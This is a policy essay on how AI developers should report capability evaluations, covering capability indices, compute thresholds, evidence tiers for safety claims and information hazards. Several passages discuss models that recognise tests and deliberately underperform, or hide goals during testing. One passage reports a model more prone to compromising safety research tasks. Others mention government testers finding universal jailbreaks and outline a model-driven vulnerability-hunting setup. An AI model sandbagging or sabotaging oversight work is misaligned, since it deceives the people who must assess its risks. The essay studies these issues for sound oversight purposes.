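Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. A model with an ability of 150 is 4.6 above that difficulty. Multiplying this gap by each slope gives 0.966 for ARC-AGI and 0.368 for WeirdML, which the formula converts to expected scores of 72% and 59%. The calculation also works backwards, so a score of 72% on ARC-AGI or 59% on WeirdML indicates an ability of about 150.

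A 5-percentage-point drop in the WeirdML score would lower the implied ability by about 2.5 points, while the same drop on ARC-AGI would lower it by only about 1.1. A steep benchmark, where a small change in ability changes the score a lot, therefore estimates a model's ability more precisely, as long as that ability is close to the benchmark's difficulty. Models well above that level all score nearly 100%, so their scores barely distinguish them.

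Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, and it publishes a range that contains the model's ability with 90% probability if the method's assumptions hold. The numbers on the scale are arbitrary (adding 10 to every ability and difficulty wouldn't change the predictions), so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the index to IQ because assumptions in the method determine how much ability a point represents. A rise from 130 to 140 isn't necessarily as large an improvement as one from 150 to 160.

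### The companies' own measures

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, called AECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that Anthropic combines internal and external benchmarks and doesn't need to run every model on every benchmark. This suits the disclosure well because a developer can include sealed tests in a score without revealing the questions. But outsiders can't recalculate the score or compare it directly with Epoch AI's public scores.

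The most detailed figures come from charts that Anthropic published in December 2026. An account of the charts by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives scores of 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, 177.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, and 186.3 for an unreleased model from November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal setup but OpenAI's in the publicly available setup, and that difference could easily account for the one-point gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

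An index can also help define a threshold. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic would also count the threshold as reached if AI progress ran at twice its previous rate, plausibly in large part because of automation, and seemed likely to speed up further. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, reports an Anthropic estimate that growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times as fast, with the release of Claude Opus 4.5 as the turning point. That is close to double, but the ratio depends on the choice of turning point and on the assumption that a point means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale.

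Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different general measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He suggested that developers compare models by pretraining loss, and published OpenAI's own figures. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. It reflects a broad range of abilities in one number and doesn't saturate as easily as ordinary benchmarks. It might also give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for.

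Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss "an excellent research tool" but objects to basing a limit on it, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss indicates the least it can probably do, but not the most.

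Loss is also hard to compare between companies, because they divide text into different units and measure loss on different data. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses more units per word, which makes its loss per unit look lower. A developer could still usefully report how loss has changed from one of its models to the next.

### Why training compute is a weak proxy

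Developers usually state training compute as the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Regulators like this measure because a developer can count the operations, or estimate them in advance, without testing the model. California and New York both use 10²⁶ operations to identify frontier models. But Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had generally overestimated how many operations the models took.

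The main reason is that training methods have improved quickly. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms became about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train one year would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ the next. A fixed limit would soon miss models as capable as those it once covered. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for a limit of 10²⁵. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ in any single training run.

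Computing power is still important. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies also need it for experiments and for generating training data. A computing figure for one training run leaves out most of that work. It also doesn't show what the model learned, so two models with the same figure could differ widely in their biology or hacking abilities.

Anthropic's statement covers "most" of its models and does not name them. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. A commenter argues in reply that the most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, could still have exceeded 10²⁶ operations. The disclosure should give the training compute for a particular snapshot, or at least a range. A high figure would be a good reason to test a model thoroughly, though a model with a low figure could still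 be unsafe.

### Reached, ruled out or not ruled out

Developers often have to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, and a simple yes or no can hide how much they know. "No" might mean that tests showed the model lacked the ability, or that the tests were inconclusive. The disclosure should allow three answers:

- Reached: the evidence shows that the model has the ability.
- Ruled out: the evidence shows that the model lacks the ability, even after the developer allows for measurement error and better elicitation.
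- Not ruled out: the evidence doesn't settle the question.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a public index score of 153.99 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with a 90% range from 151.54 to 158.38. If a policy set a threshold at 155, the right answer would be "not ruled out", because the range extends more than three points above the threshold. A developer that looked only at the main score would answer "no". With a threshold of 150, the answer would be "reached", because the whole range lies above it.

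With a threshold of 160, the whole range lies below it and "ruled out" looks justified. But the range reflects only uncertainty in fitting the benchmark scores, not the chance that someone finds better prompts or tools after release. If the developer thought better elicitation could add three points, the upper end would become 161.38 and the answer would again be "not ruled out". These thresholds are invented, and an actual threshold for biological weapons would need evidence about biology instead of a general score.

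A claim that a capability is "ruled out" is becoming harder to justify. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that developers justify releases partly by putting an upper limit on the risk. When a model gets nearly everything right on the hardest available test, the test can no longer supply that limit. The post suggests using problems that nobody has solved yet. Models would be less likely to get nearly all of these right, but failing to solve an open mathematics problem would reveal little about whether a model could help with a weapon.

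Of the three answers, developers might choose "not ruled out" every time because it commits them to nothing. That answer should therefore have a practical consequence, such as applying the same safeguards as if the model had reached the threshold. The developer should also state what evidence would change its answer. A developer could also publish a probability, which would tell readers more if there were a sound way to calculate it. But for a threshold that depends on the meaning of "significantly", a figure such as 37% would look more precise than it was, and a rough indication of likelihood would be more honest. For example, according to *CB Threat Models*, notes on Anthropic's policy, Claude Mythos Preview had "likely crossed" CB-1.

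### The precautionary case of ChatGPT agent

OpenAI faced this problem in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that could research a subject on the web, operate a browser and run code. It included deep research, an earlier tool that OpenAI had described as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In the *ChatGPT agent System Card*, published on July 17, OpenAI reported that it was treating the launch as High in biology and chemistry and had turned on the safeguards required at that level. It also wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its definition of High.

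This was a sensible decision, because waiting for conclusive evidence would have meant releasing the model with weaker protections in the meantime. The label was less satisfactory. OpenAI explained its reasoning, but anyone who saw only "High" in a later summary would not know that the company had acted as a precaution. If a later model were also labeled High, but on strong rather than inconclusive evidence, someone comparing the two might miss the change.

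The disclosure would record the finding as "not ruled out" and the response as "High safeguards". Separating the two would also help when a developer decides to relax its safeguards. A developer that had found that the model reached the threshold would have to explain why that finding was wrong or why other protections were enough. If it had added the safeguards only as a precaution, a better test might show whether they were needed.

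### What must accompany a class

A class is of little use without information about how the developer arrived at it. Five details should accompany each one:

- Domain: the particular ability that the class covers. "High" in biology doesn't imply "High" in cybersecurity, and "biology" and "biology and chemistry" are different domains.
- Threshold text and version: the exact wording that the developer applied. A reference to CB-2 alone would leave readers unsure whether it meant the wording before or after May 2026.
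- Elicitation: the setup behind the result, and whether it was stronger than the one customers get.
- Date: when the developer ran the tests and reached its conclusion. For an index score, it should also give the date of the calculation, because Epoch AI updates its data periodically and a score can change although the model hasn't.
- Margin: how far the model is from the threshold, in which direction, and how uncertain the developer is.

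A developer can easily state the margin when the threshold is a numerical score. When the threshold is described in words, the developer could list what the model still lacks, as Anthropic did with the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold for novel weapons. A list is less precise than a number, but outside experts can use it to check whether later models still have those weaknesses.

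### A model that is unusually good at hacking

A general index combines many skills, so it can hide an exceptional one. Imagine a model that scores 150 on the index but is as good at hacking as a typical model with a score of 165. On a hacking benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.1, the formula predicts a score of 27% for an ability of 150. This model would get about 62%. If only a few of the benchmarks in the index involved hacking, its overall score would rise only slightly, because Epoch AI's method would treat much of the difference as noise in those benchmarks.

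A model's hacking skill does not always match its general ability. *Claude Opus 5* by Mowshowitz describes a model that matches or beats Claude Fable 5 on many practical tasks but is weaker at offensive hacking, partly because Anthropic avoided training that would improve that skill. A developer that chose the opposite training could presumably produce a model with ordinary general ability and unusual hacking skill. Training compute would not reveal the hacking skill either, since the extra training might add little to the total.

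One response is to give each model several scores. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* extends the index to four kinds of skill because a single number can't rank people and models correctly on both abstract puzzles and advanced science questions. Most people do very well on the puzzles and close to chance on the science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. Four scores are better than one, but hacking might still be only a small part of one of them.

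The disclosure therefore needs a separate class for each dangerous domain, whatever the general score. In this case the developer might report an index score of 150 and a class of "reached" for its cybersecurity threshold. It should also say when a domain result is much higher than the index would predict. Otherwise a customer or official who relied on the general score might assume the model needed only ordinary safeguards.

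### A model that may recognize a test

All of this assumes that a model does its best when tested. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that AI systems may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". Pachocki expects models to become more aware of evaluations as pretraining improves. A model that recognized a test of dangerous abilities might deliberately do badly, making its low score misleading.

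Good behavior in a test is also open to doubt. Anthropic ran automated checks for misaligned behavior on four models that had gone through the same batch of later training. 机器之心 reports that the scores, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Claude Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan took this as tentative evidence that stronger pretraining makes a model easier to align. But Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was in a test, and it may have behaved better partly for that reason.

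If a model completes a dangerous task without cheating or having memorized the solution, it has shown that it can do the task, so its awareness of the test doesn't weaken the case for "reached". A failure supports "ruled out" only when the developer has good reason to think the model was trying. To check, the developer might train the model further on similar tasks to see whether its score suddenly jumps, or compare its test results with what it does in ordinary use. Without such evidence, the answer should be "not ruled out".

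Pretraining loss could be more useful for stating a model's capability than for limiting development. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, and it gives a rough minimum for the ability they should expect. A model with an unusually low loss and surprisingly poor test results would deserve a closer look. However, Kaplan warns that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing how it ends pretraining. A high loss would therefore not rule out a dangerous ability.

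## Showing what evidence supports each claim

In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model scored 0.58 on a virology knowledge test on which human experts averaged 0.221. It also concludes that the model does not reach the CB-2 threshold. The score is a descriptive claim about what the model did on the test. The conclusion is a normative claim that the model is on the safe side of that threshold, and developers use such judgments to justify a release.

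A normative claim needs more support because it can be wrong even when every score behind it is right. The test may not measure the ability that matters, the testers may have failed to draw it out, or the safeguards in the test may differ from the ones customers get. Samadi (2026) argues in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* that readers should be able to follow each step from the task to the result, the threshold, the safeguards and the remaining risk. Samadi's main example is OpenAI's card for GPT-4o, which rates the model's persuasiveness "Medium". That label alone doesn't show that, by OpenAI's preregistered thresholds, the model's voice was low risk and its text only "marginally" crossed into medium.

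Claims that a model lacks something are especially hard to support. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) points out that a model that hides a goal during testing leaves the same record as one that never had it, so tests of behavior can't show that a model has no hidden objectives. The paper calls a safety claim "fragile", though not necessarily false, if outsiders can't repeat the check under comparable conditions or if the evidence doesn't justify the conclusion.

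The claims that most need supporting evidence are often published with the least. Researchers who report an ordinary image-recognition result usually release their code and test set, while a developer who reports that a model gives no dangerous help with weapons may publish only a prose summary. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, May 2026) calls this an "evidential inversion". Its proposal concerns papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but much of it would suit the disclosure's evidence status field.

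### The claim inventory and the scope statement

The proposal first defines a normative claim as one that a paper's abstract, conclusion or policy discussion uses to support a deployment decision or to argue that a model is above or below a threshold or that safeguards are adequate. A benchmark score alone doesn't count. Vishwarupe and colleagues also include any paper that reports a test of certain dangerous abilities, such as autonomous hacking or self-replication, whatever the result. They do this to stop authors from avoiding the rules by testing a small model or playing down their findings.

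Authors would then write a claim inventory. For each claim, they would give its scope, the material needed to check it, who can see that material, and what makes the result uncertain. The material might include the prompts, the grading rules and an identifier for the model version.

An inventory would make it harder to play down a bad result. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, describes a finding by the UK's AI safety institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula's researchers objected that Anthropic reported this quietly in the card, beneath a reassuring headline. In an inventory, the finding and the headline claim would each have an entry, so readers could compare them.

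Each claim also needs a scope statement with four parts:

- System: the version that the authors tested, such as a training checkpoint, a launch candidate, a version with its refusals relaxed, or the product customers use.
- Environment: whether they tested it offline, in live use, or in a protected copy of the live system.
- Components: the prompting methods, graders, monitors, filters and human reviewers involved.
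- Uncertainty: for example, errors by the grader, differences between the test and real use, or the chance that the model recognized the test.

If authors leave this out or keep it vague, reviewers would treat the claim as "scope-limited", even if all the evidence is public.

The Mythos 5.1 card shows why the statement should accompany each result. Anthropic writes at the start of its summary of findings that it ran all the evaluations "in this section" on the final snapshot. Two pages later, it explains that several scores relevant to CB-1 came from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, because refusals would have lowered them. A reader who stopped before then would be wrong about which snapshot produced those scores.

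### Three tiers of evidence

Vishwarupe and colleagues sort claims into three tiers by how widely the evidence can be shared. A claim is public if its evidence can be published without materially raising the risk of misuse. It is controlled if the evidence can't be published on those terms but qualified reviewers can examine it in confidence, and restricted if neither is possible.

| Tier | What the authors provide | What the claim can support |
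|---|---|---|
| Public | Prompts, code, grading rules, data or substitutes for it, and the model version, so that others can rerun the test | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Controlled | The evidence itself to confidential reviewers, and a public summary with reasons for any redactions | Strong conclusions, with qualifications |
| Restricted | The claim, and an explanation of why neither publication nor confidential review is possible | Background only |

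Most importantly, authors must narrow each claim to what the reviewable evidence supports. They could mention a restricted claim as background, but they couldn't use it to argue that a model is below a threshold, that its safeguards are adequate, or that the evidence supports its release. If a paper's main result depended on a restricted claim, NeurIPS would not accept it as an empirical safety paper.

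The tiers matter because two developers can report the same result with very different amounts of evidence. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) proposes a way to measure the difference. If R is how fully someone could reconstruct a result from the evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, then the "overclaim gap" between two sets of evidence, A and B, is:

G = |R(A) − R(B)|

Suppose two developers both report that attacks on their model succeed 5% of the time. If one developer's records score 0.9 and the other's 0.3, the gap is 0.6. But if both score 0.3, the gap is zero, so readers would also need the individual scores.

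### Three claims about a fictional model

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the scheme with an imaginary paper about a model called Frontier-7B. Its authors have trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and they make three claims:

- Controlled: on 2,400 secret prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the model does not exceed the threshold for "medium uplift".
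- Public: on a public set of harmful prompts, the training raised the share that the model refuses from 71% to 94%. The 95% confidence interval for this 23-point rise runs from 19.4 to 26.7 points. (The example's wording is that training "reduces" refusals, which must be a slip.)
- Restricted: 90 days of monitoring after deployment suggest that incidents have not escalated.

According to its scope statement, the controlled claim is based on offline tests of a launch candidate with its refusals relaxed and its other safeguards turned off. The tests used simple prompts and gave the model no agent tools.

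Confidential reviewers examine the secret prompts and find the claim "adequately supported within the stated scope", with three caveats. The AI grader disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample. The evaluation also did not test the model as an agent or check whether it recognized that it was being tested.

The public can learn a good deal from these caveats without seeing the prompts. If the grader's 8% disagreement rate held for the whole test, it would have disagreed with people on about 192 of the 2,400 prompts. That would matter if the model came close to the threshold, but the example doesn't give the margin. The example also contradicts itself, because its scope statement says the grader's error rate had not been estimated. A real panel should have sent that back for correction.

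The remaining claim is only that the model did not exceed the threshold in an offline test without agent tools. The imaginary paper's title goes further, saying that the training "reduces" help with weapons to below the threshold. None of the three claims compares that help before and after training, so the title should also claim less.

### The precedent in computer science

Vishwarupe and colleagues modelled their labels on the badges that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) attaches to research papers. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020) sets out three kinds, which concern the software and data behind a paper. One shows that the authors have put this material in a permanent public archive. Another shows that independent reviewers have audited the material, which need not be public. The third shows that another team has obtained the paper's main results.

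ACM treats these badges as independent, so authors can earn the first for material that nobody has checked. The three-tier scheme is less clear, because it would label an accepted paper with public evidence "Publicly Reproducible" even if nobody had tried to reproduce it. The disclosure should therefore record separately who can see the evidence and who has checked it.

ACM's experience also shows that labels need version numbers. In the older version of the policy, "Results Reproduced" means that another team got the results without the authors' material. ACM later swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" to match usage elsewhere in science. In the current wording, which sysartifacts' *Badges* quotes, the label means that the other team used some of the authors' material.

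### Adapting the scheme for companies

At NeurIPS, authors would propose a tier and reviewers would decide whether to accept it. A panel could tell authors that their evidence wasn't sensitive enough to keep private, and the conference could reject a paper if its authors claimed secrecy in bad faith. A company publishes its own system card, so nobody can reject it.

The developer could propose the label for each claim, but only an outside reviewer should be able to mark a claim as confidentially reviewed. The reviewer would add a name, a date and a note of what the review covered. Without these details, the claim would be labeled "seen only by the developer". The developer could mark evidence as public only if it had released enough for others to rerun the test.

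The shrinking rule also needs adjusting, because a company has to decide whether to release a model even when nobody else can examine its evidence. The company should be free to report its verdict, but as its staff's judgment, not as an established finding. For example, it could write "Our staff concluded that the model does not reach CB-2" but not simply "the model does not reach CB-2".

NeurIPS would let authors appeal a tier. Outside researchers, customers and competitors are the most likely to object to a company's disclosure, so they should be able to contest a label too. The developer would have a fixed time to reply, perhaps 30 days. If the two sides still disagreed, the developer would mark the label as disputed and ask an outside reviewer to decide. Someone would have to screen out frivolous complaints, particularly from competitors.

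Labels on normative claims should also expire, because readers take a company's statement about risk as current. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" rather than "very low", because recent incidents had made the company less certain. The earlier rating of "very low" may have been reasonable when Anthropic made it, but it was out of date by September. A label should lapse on a set date, or sooner if the developer changes the snapshot, the safeguards or the threshold, or if an incident casts doubt on the claim. Descriptive claims don't need an expiry date, because a correctly recorded score of 0.58 for a named snapshot on a given date stays true.

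### STREAM and the quality of the reporting

*STREAM (ChemBio)* offers a checklist for judging whether a developer has described a test well enough for anyone to interpret the score, which a label doesn't show. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote it for chemical and biological benchmarks after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat the test concerns, how the testers built and graded it, how they elicited the model's abilities, how the model performed, what they compared it with, and how they interpreted the results. A report gets one point for meeting a criterion, half a point for partly meeting it, and nothing otherwise. Some criteria apply only to tests with human graders or only to tests with AI graders, so usually fewer than 28 apply to any one test.

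One criterion covers which scores would show that a model has or lacks the dangerous ability, and whether the developer chose them before the test. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, the developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score would be only minor evidence that it has them, and the developer would have to test further.

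Under STREAM, a developer can leave out sensitive details without losing points if it shares them with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party confirms the relevant facts in the report. STREAM covers only how tests are reported, so a developer could get full marks for clearly describing a bad test.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports appeared in spring 2025, before STREAM existed. Of the 23 criteria counted, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met by at least one, and the other seven were met by none.

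The reports did worse at documenting individual tests. For its best-documented test, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria. The equivalent figures for the Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reports were 11 of 23 and 5 of 19. None of the reports included a sample question, a full account of the elicitation, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

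Some of the omissions affected what readers would conclude. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggests no progress. OpenAI used a format in which the model picks one answer. SecureBio, which helped create the test, used a harder format in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommended method, because SecureBio published it after OpenAI's report, but OpenAI could have warned readers that its version was easier.

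Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the other three. The comparison is rough because the experts took the virology test in a harder format than the model did.

The Opus 4 report covers a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Readers can't tell whether the questions required planning or only recall of facts. One example question with the dangerous details removed would have helped. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) advised developers to include such a question and redact hazards such as the name of the virus. The Forum is the industry's own body, and it published this advice in March 2025, before any of the three reports appeared.

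Reed and colleagues also helped write STREAM, which may have made them more likely to see omissions as important. But they sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalizing them, and they chose reports that were among the most detailed of the time. A July 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, found no dangerous-capability results for DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 or GLM-4. These figures are now old, and some reporting has improved. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic gives a notable score for each automated CB-1 test and discloses that it updated its version of the virology test. Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on the old version, but Mythos 5 leads by 0.59 to 0.55 on the new one. Anthropic doesn't think the change matters for its CB-1 judgment, but without the disclosure, readers might have thought the models themselves had changed.

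### Objections to evidence labels

One objection that Vishwarupe and colleagues answer is that some evidence is too dangerous to release. They reply that only the public tier requires publication. They are right, but for some of the most dangerous abilities even confidential review may be impossible, and developers could then make only weak claims about them.

Companies might also game the labels. Vishwarupe and colleagues respond that reviewers check the tier and that authors can't use a restricted claim to justify a release. This should work against false labels, but a company could get around the rule for spotting normative claims by printing only a score in its system card and saying the model is safe in a launch announcement or an interview. The rule should therefore cover everything a company publishes about a release.

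Readers may also take an accurate label to mean more than it does. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for presenting test results in a common format, warns that developers may treat a high score for complete documentation as proof of a rigorous test. A label such as "confidentially reviewed" carries the same risk. The Frontier-7B example suggests that printing the reviewers' caveats next to the label would partly remedy this.

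The reply about reviewers is weaker. Few people are qualified to judge this evidence, and many of them have worked with the companies. Vishwarupe and colleagues would exclude reviewers who had written a paper with the authors in the past five years or taken money from the authors' organization in the past two, and would log who looked at the evidence. Their main text limits the panel to unaffiliated academics and staff of government AI institutes, but an appendix also allows evaluation organizations that don't get a majority of their funding from any one frontier developer, so an organization that got 49% of its money from one company would qualify.

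Strict rules would also shrink an already small pool of reviewers. The proposed pilot would cover at most five papers per round, and five to seven reviewers would share 40 to 60 hours of work on each. Each reviewer would spend roughly 6 to 12 hours on a paper, whereas METR had 10 business days with Opus 5.5. Spreading the work among several institutions, as Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest, would ease bottlenecks but wouldn't create more experts. Companies should therefore reserve confidential review for the few claims that determine whether a model needs stronger safeguards.

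A model that hid its abilities during a test could mislead even perfect reviewers. Seth and Sankarapu therefore want reviewers to examine the model's internal activity as well. They cite an experiment in which simple classifiers trained on that activity caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones, but they accept that such methods aren't yet mature enough to settle the question alone. Authors must at least acknowledge the problem in Vishwarupe and colleagues' scope statement, and the reviewers in the Frontier-7B example raise it too.

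Finally, companies might respond by publishing less. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the prestige of a NeurIPS paper, and that readers learn something about a claim when a company can't satisfy even confidential reviewers. The first point may hold for a conference, although badges have a mixed record as an incentive. Data sharing rose at one psychology journal after it introduced badges, but offering a badge made no noticeable difference in a trial with 160 medical papers. A company gains no such prestige from its own system card, and companies have already become less willing to take part in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The second point holds only if the company publishes the claim and admits that nobody else has checked it, because readers have no label to interpret if the claim is left out.

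## Deciding what is too dangerous or too sensitive to publish

A company can cite security as its reason for leaving a claim out of its disclosure. But "security" can refer to at least four different harms, and most information can cause only one or two of them. A rival might want to know a model's training budget, for example, but that figure would not help someone plan a cyberattack. Developers should therefore name the harm that each withheld item could cause, instead of sealing a whole chapter.

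### Four harms

Attackers gain most from details they can act on directly, such as a virus design or an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), and almost nothing from a test score.

Disclosing how a developer trained a model and where it is putting its computing power helps its competitors. Most of the harm falls on the developer, so this is a weaker reason for secrecy than public safety, unless the disclosure pushes rivals to hurry, as Charnock and colleagues fear. Companies also sometimes choose to share this kind of information. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have published figures on pretraining loss and training compute.

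Publishing a test can spoil it, because the questions may end up in the training data of later models. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem with hacking tests built on known flaws. To avoid it, the researchers had the model look for unreported flaws. Publishing questions and answers can spoil a harmless mathematics exam as much as a weapons test, but publishing scores does not spoil either.

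Finally, a description of safeguards can help people get around them, especially if it includes the rules a filter applies, the signs that trigger a monitor, or any gaps the developer hasn't closed. The existence of a safeguard is rarely sensitive, and nor is a gap that has been closed. For example, Anthropic's announcing the lapse in its biology filters would have been dangerous while the lapse lasted, but afterwards publication mainly risked embarrassment, which isn't one of the four harms.

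### When publication favors defenders

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2011 paper *Information Hazards* supplied much of the vocabulary for this subject. It defines an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. Its categories include data hazards, which are specifics such as a pathogen's genetic sequence, and idea hazards, which are general ideas that a capable person could develop alone. A third category, the attention hazard, arises when a publication points attackers to the most promising of many ideas that are already public.

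Vaguer wording can remove a data hazard, but it often leaves the idea hazard and the attention hazard. A developer that withholds a virus design but says which route to a weapon worries it most has still told attackers where to look. Bostrom's paper classifies hazards but doesn't give a way to weigh them against the benefits of publishing, and someone looking for a reason to withhold information could find some hazard in almost any sentence of a system card.

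In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe compare how much a publication would help attackers with how much it would help the people trying to stop them. The balance depends on whether attackers would have learned the same thing anyway, how well each side can use it, whether a fix exists, and how easily the fix spreads. Disclosing software flaws often favors defenders because a vendor can write one patch and send it to everyone, but nobody can send out a patch that makes people immune to a new virus. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers not to assume that disclosure favors defenders in their field.

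AI may be changing the balance for software too. By custom, people who find a flaw publish it after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner, so that users have time to update. But attackers can study the patch to find the flaw it fixes. Axios reports that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. Open-source maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found. The two figures cover different software and tasks, but they suggest users may need to install patches much faster than they do now.

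Engineers have argued about security through secrecy since at least 1883, when the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher should remain safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Critics of secrecy add that outsiders find weaknesses that insiders miss, and that vendors fix flaws faster when customers know about them. Defenders reply that secrecy delays attackers and makes attacks harder, which is worthwhile as long as the system doesn't depend on it. The case for secrecy is stronger for AI safeguards than for ciphers, because a filter has no equivalent of the key. Someone who knows exactly how the filter works can practice against a copy until they find an input that gets through.

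Developers can get much of the benefit of outside scrutiny without publishing. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests. The testers found several ways to get past the filters, including "universal jailbreaks" (methods that defeat safeguards across many kinds of request). The companies used these findings to strengthen the filters.

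### A test for each item

A developer can apply these ideas by answering three questions about each item:

- What would publication add to what an adversary already has?
- What would readers lose without it?
- Would a vaguer statement, a delay or a restricted audience serve nearly as well?

The answers depend on the adversary, so the developer should state which adversary it has in mind. A government weapons laboratory may learn nothing from a paragraph that would save a novice months. The table gives plausible answers for eight common items.

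| Item | What publication adds for an adversary | What readers lose without it | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability class | Which model to seek access to | The basic fact about the danger | Publish |
| Benchmark score | Almost nothing for attackers; rivals see who is ahead | A way to compare models | Publish, with the test settings |
| Test questions | Hazardous facts in some biology tests; in any test, a chance to train on the answers | A way to judge whether the test measures the right ability | Publish a safe example and show reviewers the rest |
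| Answers to weapons questions | Possible steps toward a weapon | A way to check the experts' scores | Show vetted reviewers, and publish the scores with reasons |
| Elicitation methods | Prompts that may work on models already on sale | Evidence that the testers tried hard | Publish the tools, budget and number of attempts, but withhold prompts that work as attacks |
| Safeguard design | Ways around filters and monitors | An idea of how well the safeguards would hold | Publish their purpose and test results, and give outside testers the details |
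| Unpatched software flaw | A way into other people's systems | Proof of one example | Wait for a patch or a fixed deadline |
| Training compute | Nothing for attackers; rivals learn about the budget | A weak sign of capability | Publish a range, after a delay if necessary |

Elicitation shows why the developer should consider each case separately. Carlini and colleagues published their method for finding flaws in some detail. They ran the model in an isolated container with a program's source code and an instruction that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." The model rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. Many copies then worked on different files, and another copy checked their reports and discarded trivial ones. An attacker could easily have thought of this method and would still have needed the model. But readers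 learned that the results didn't depend on expert coaching, which is important for judging what a novice could do.

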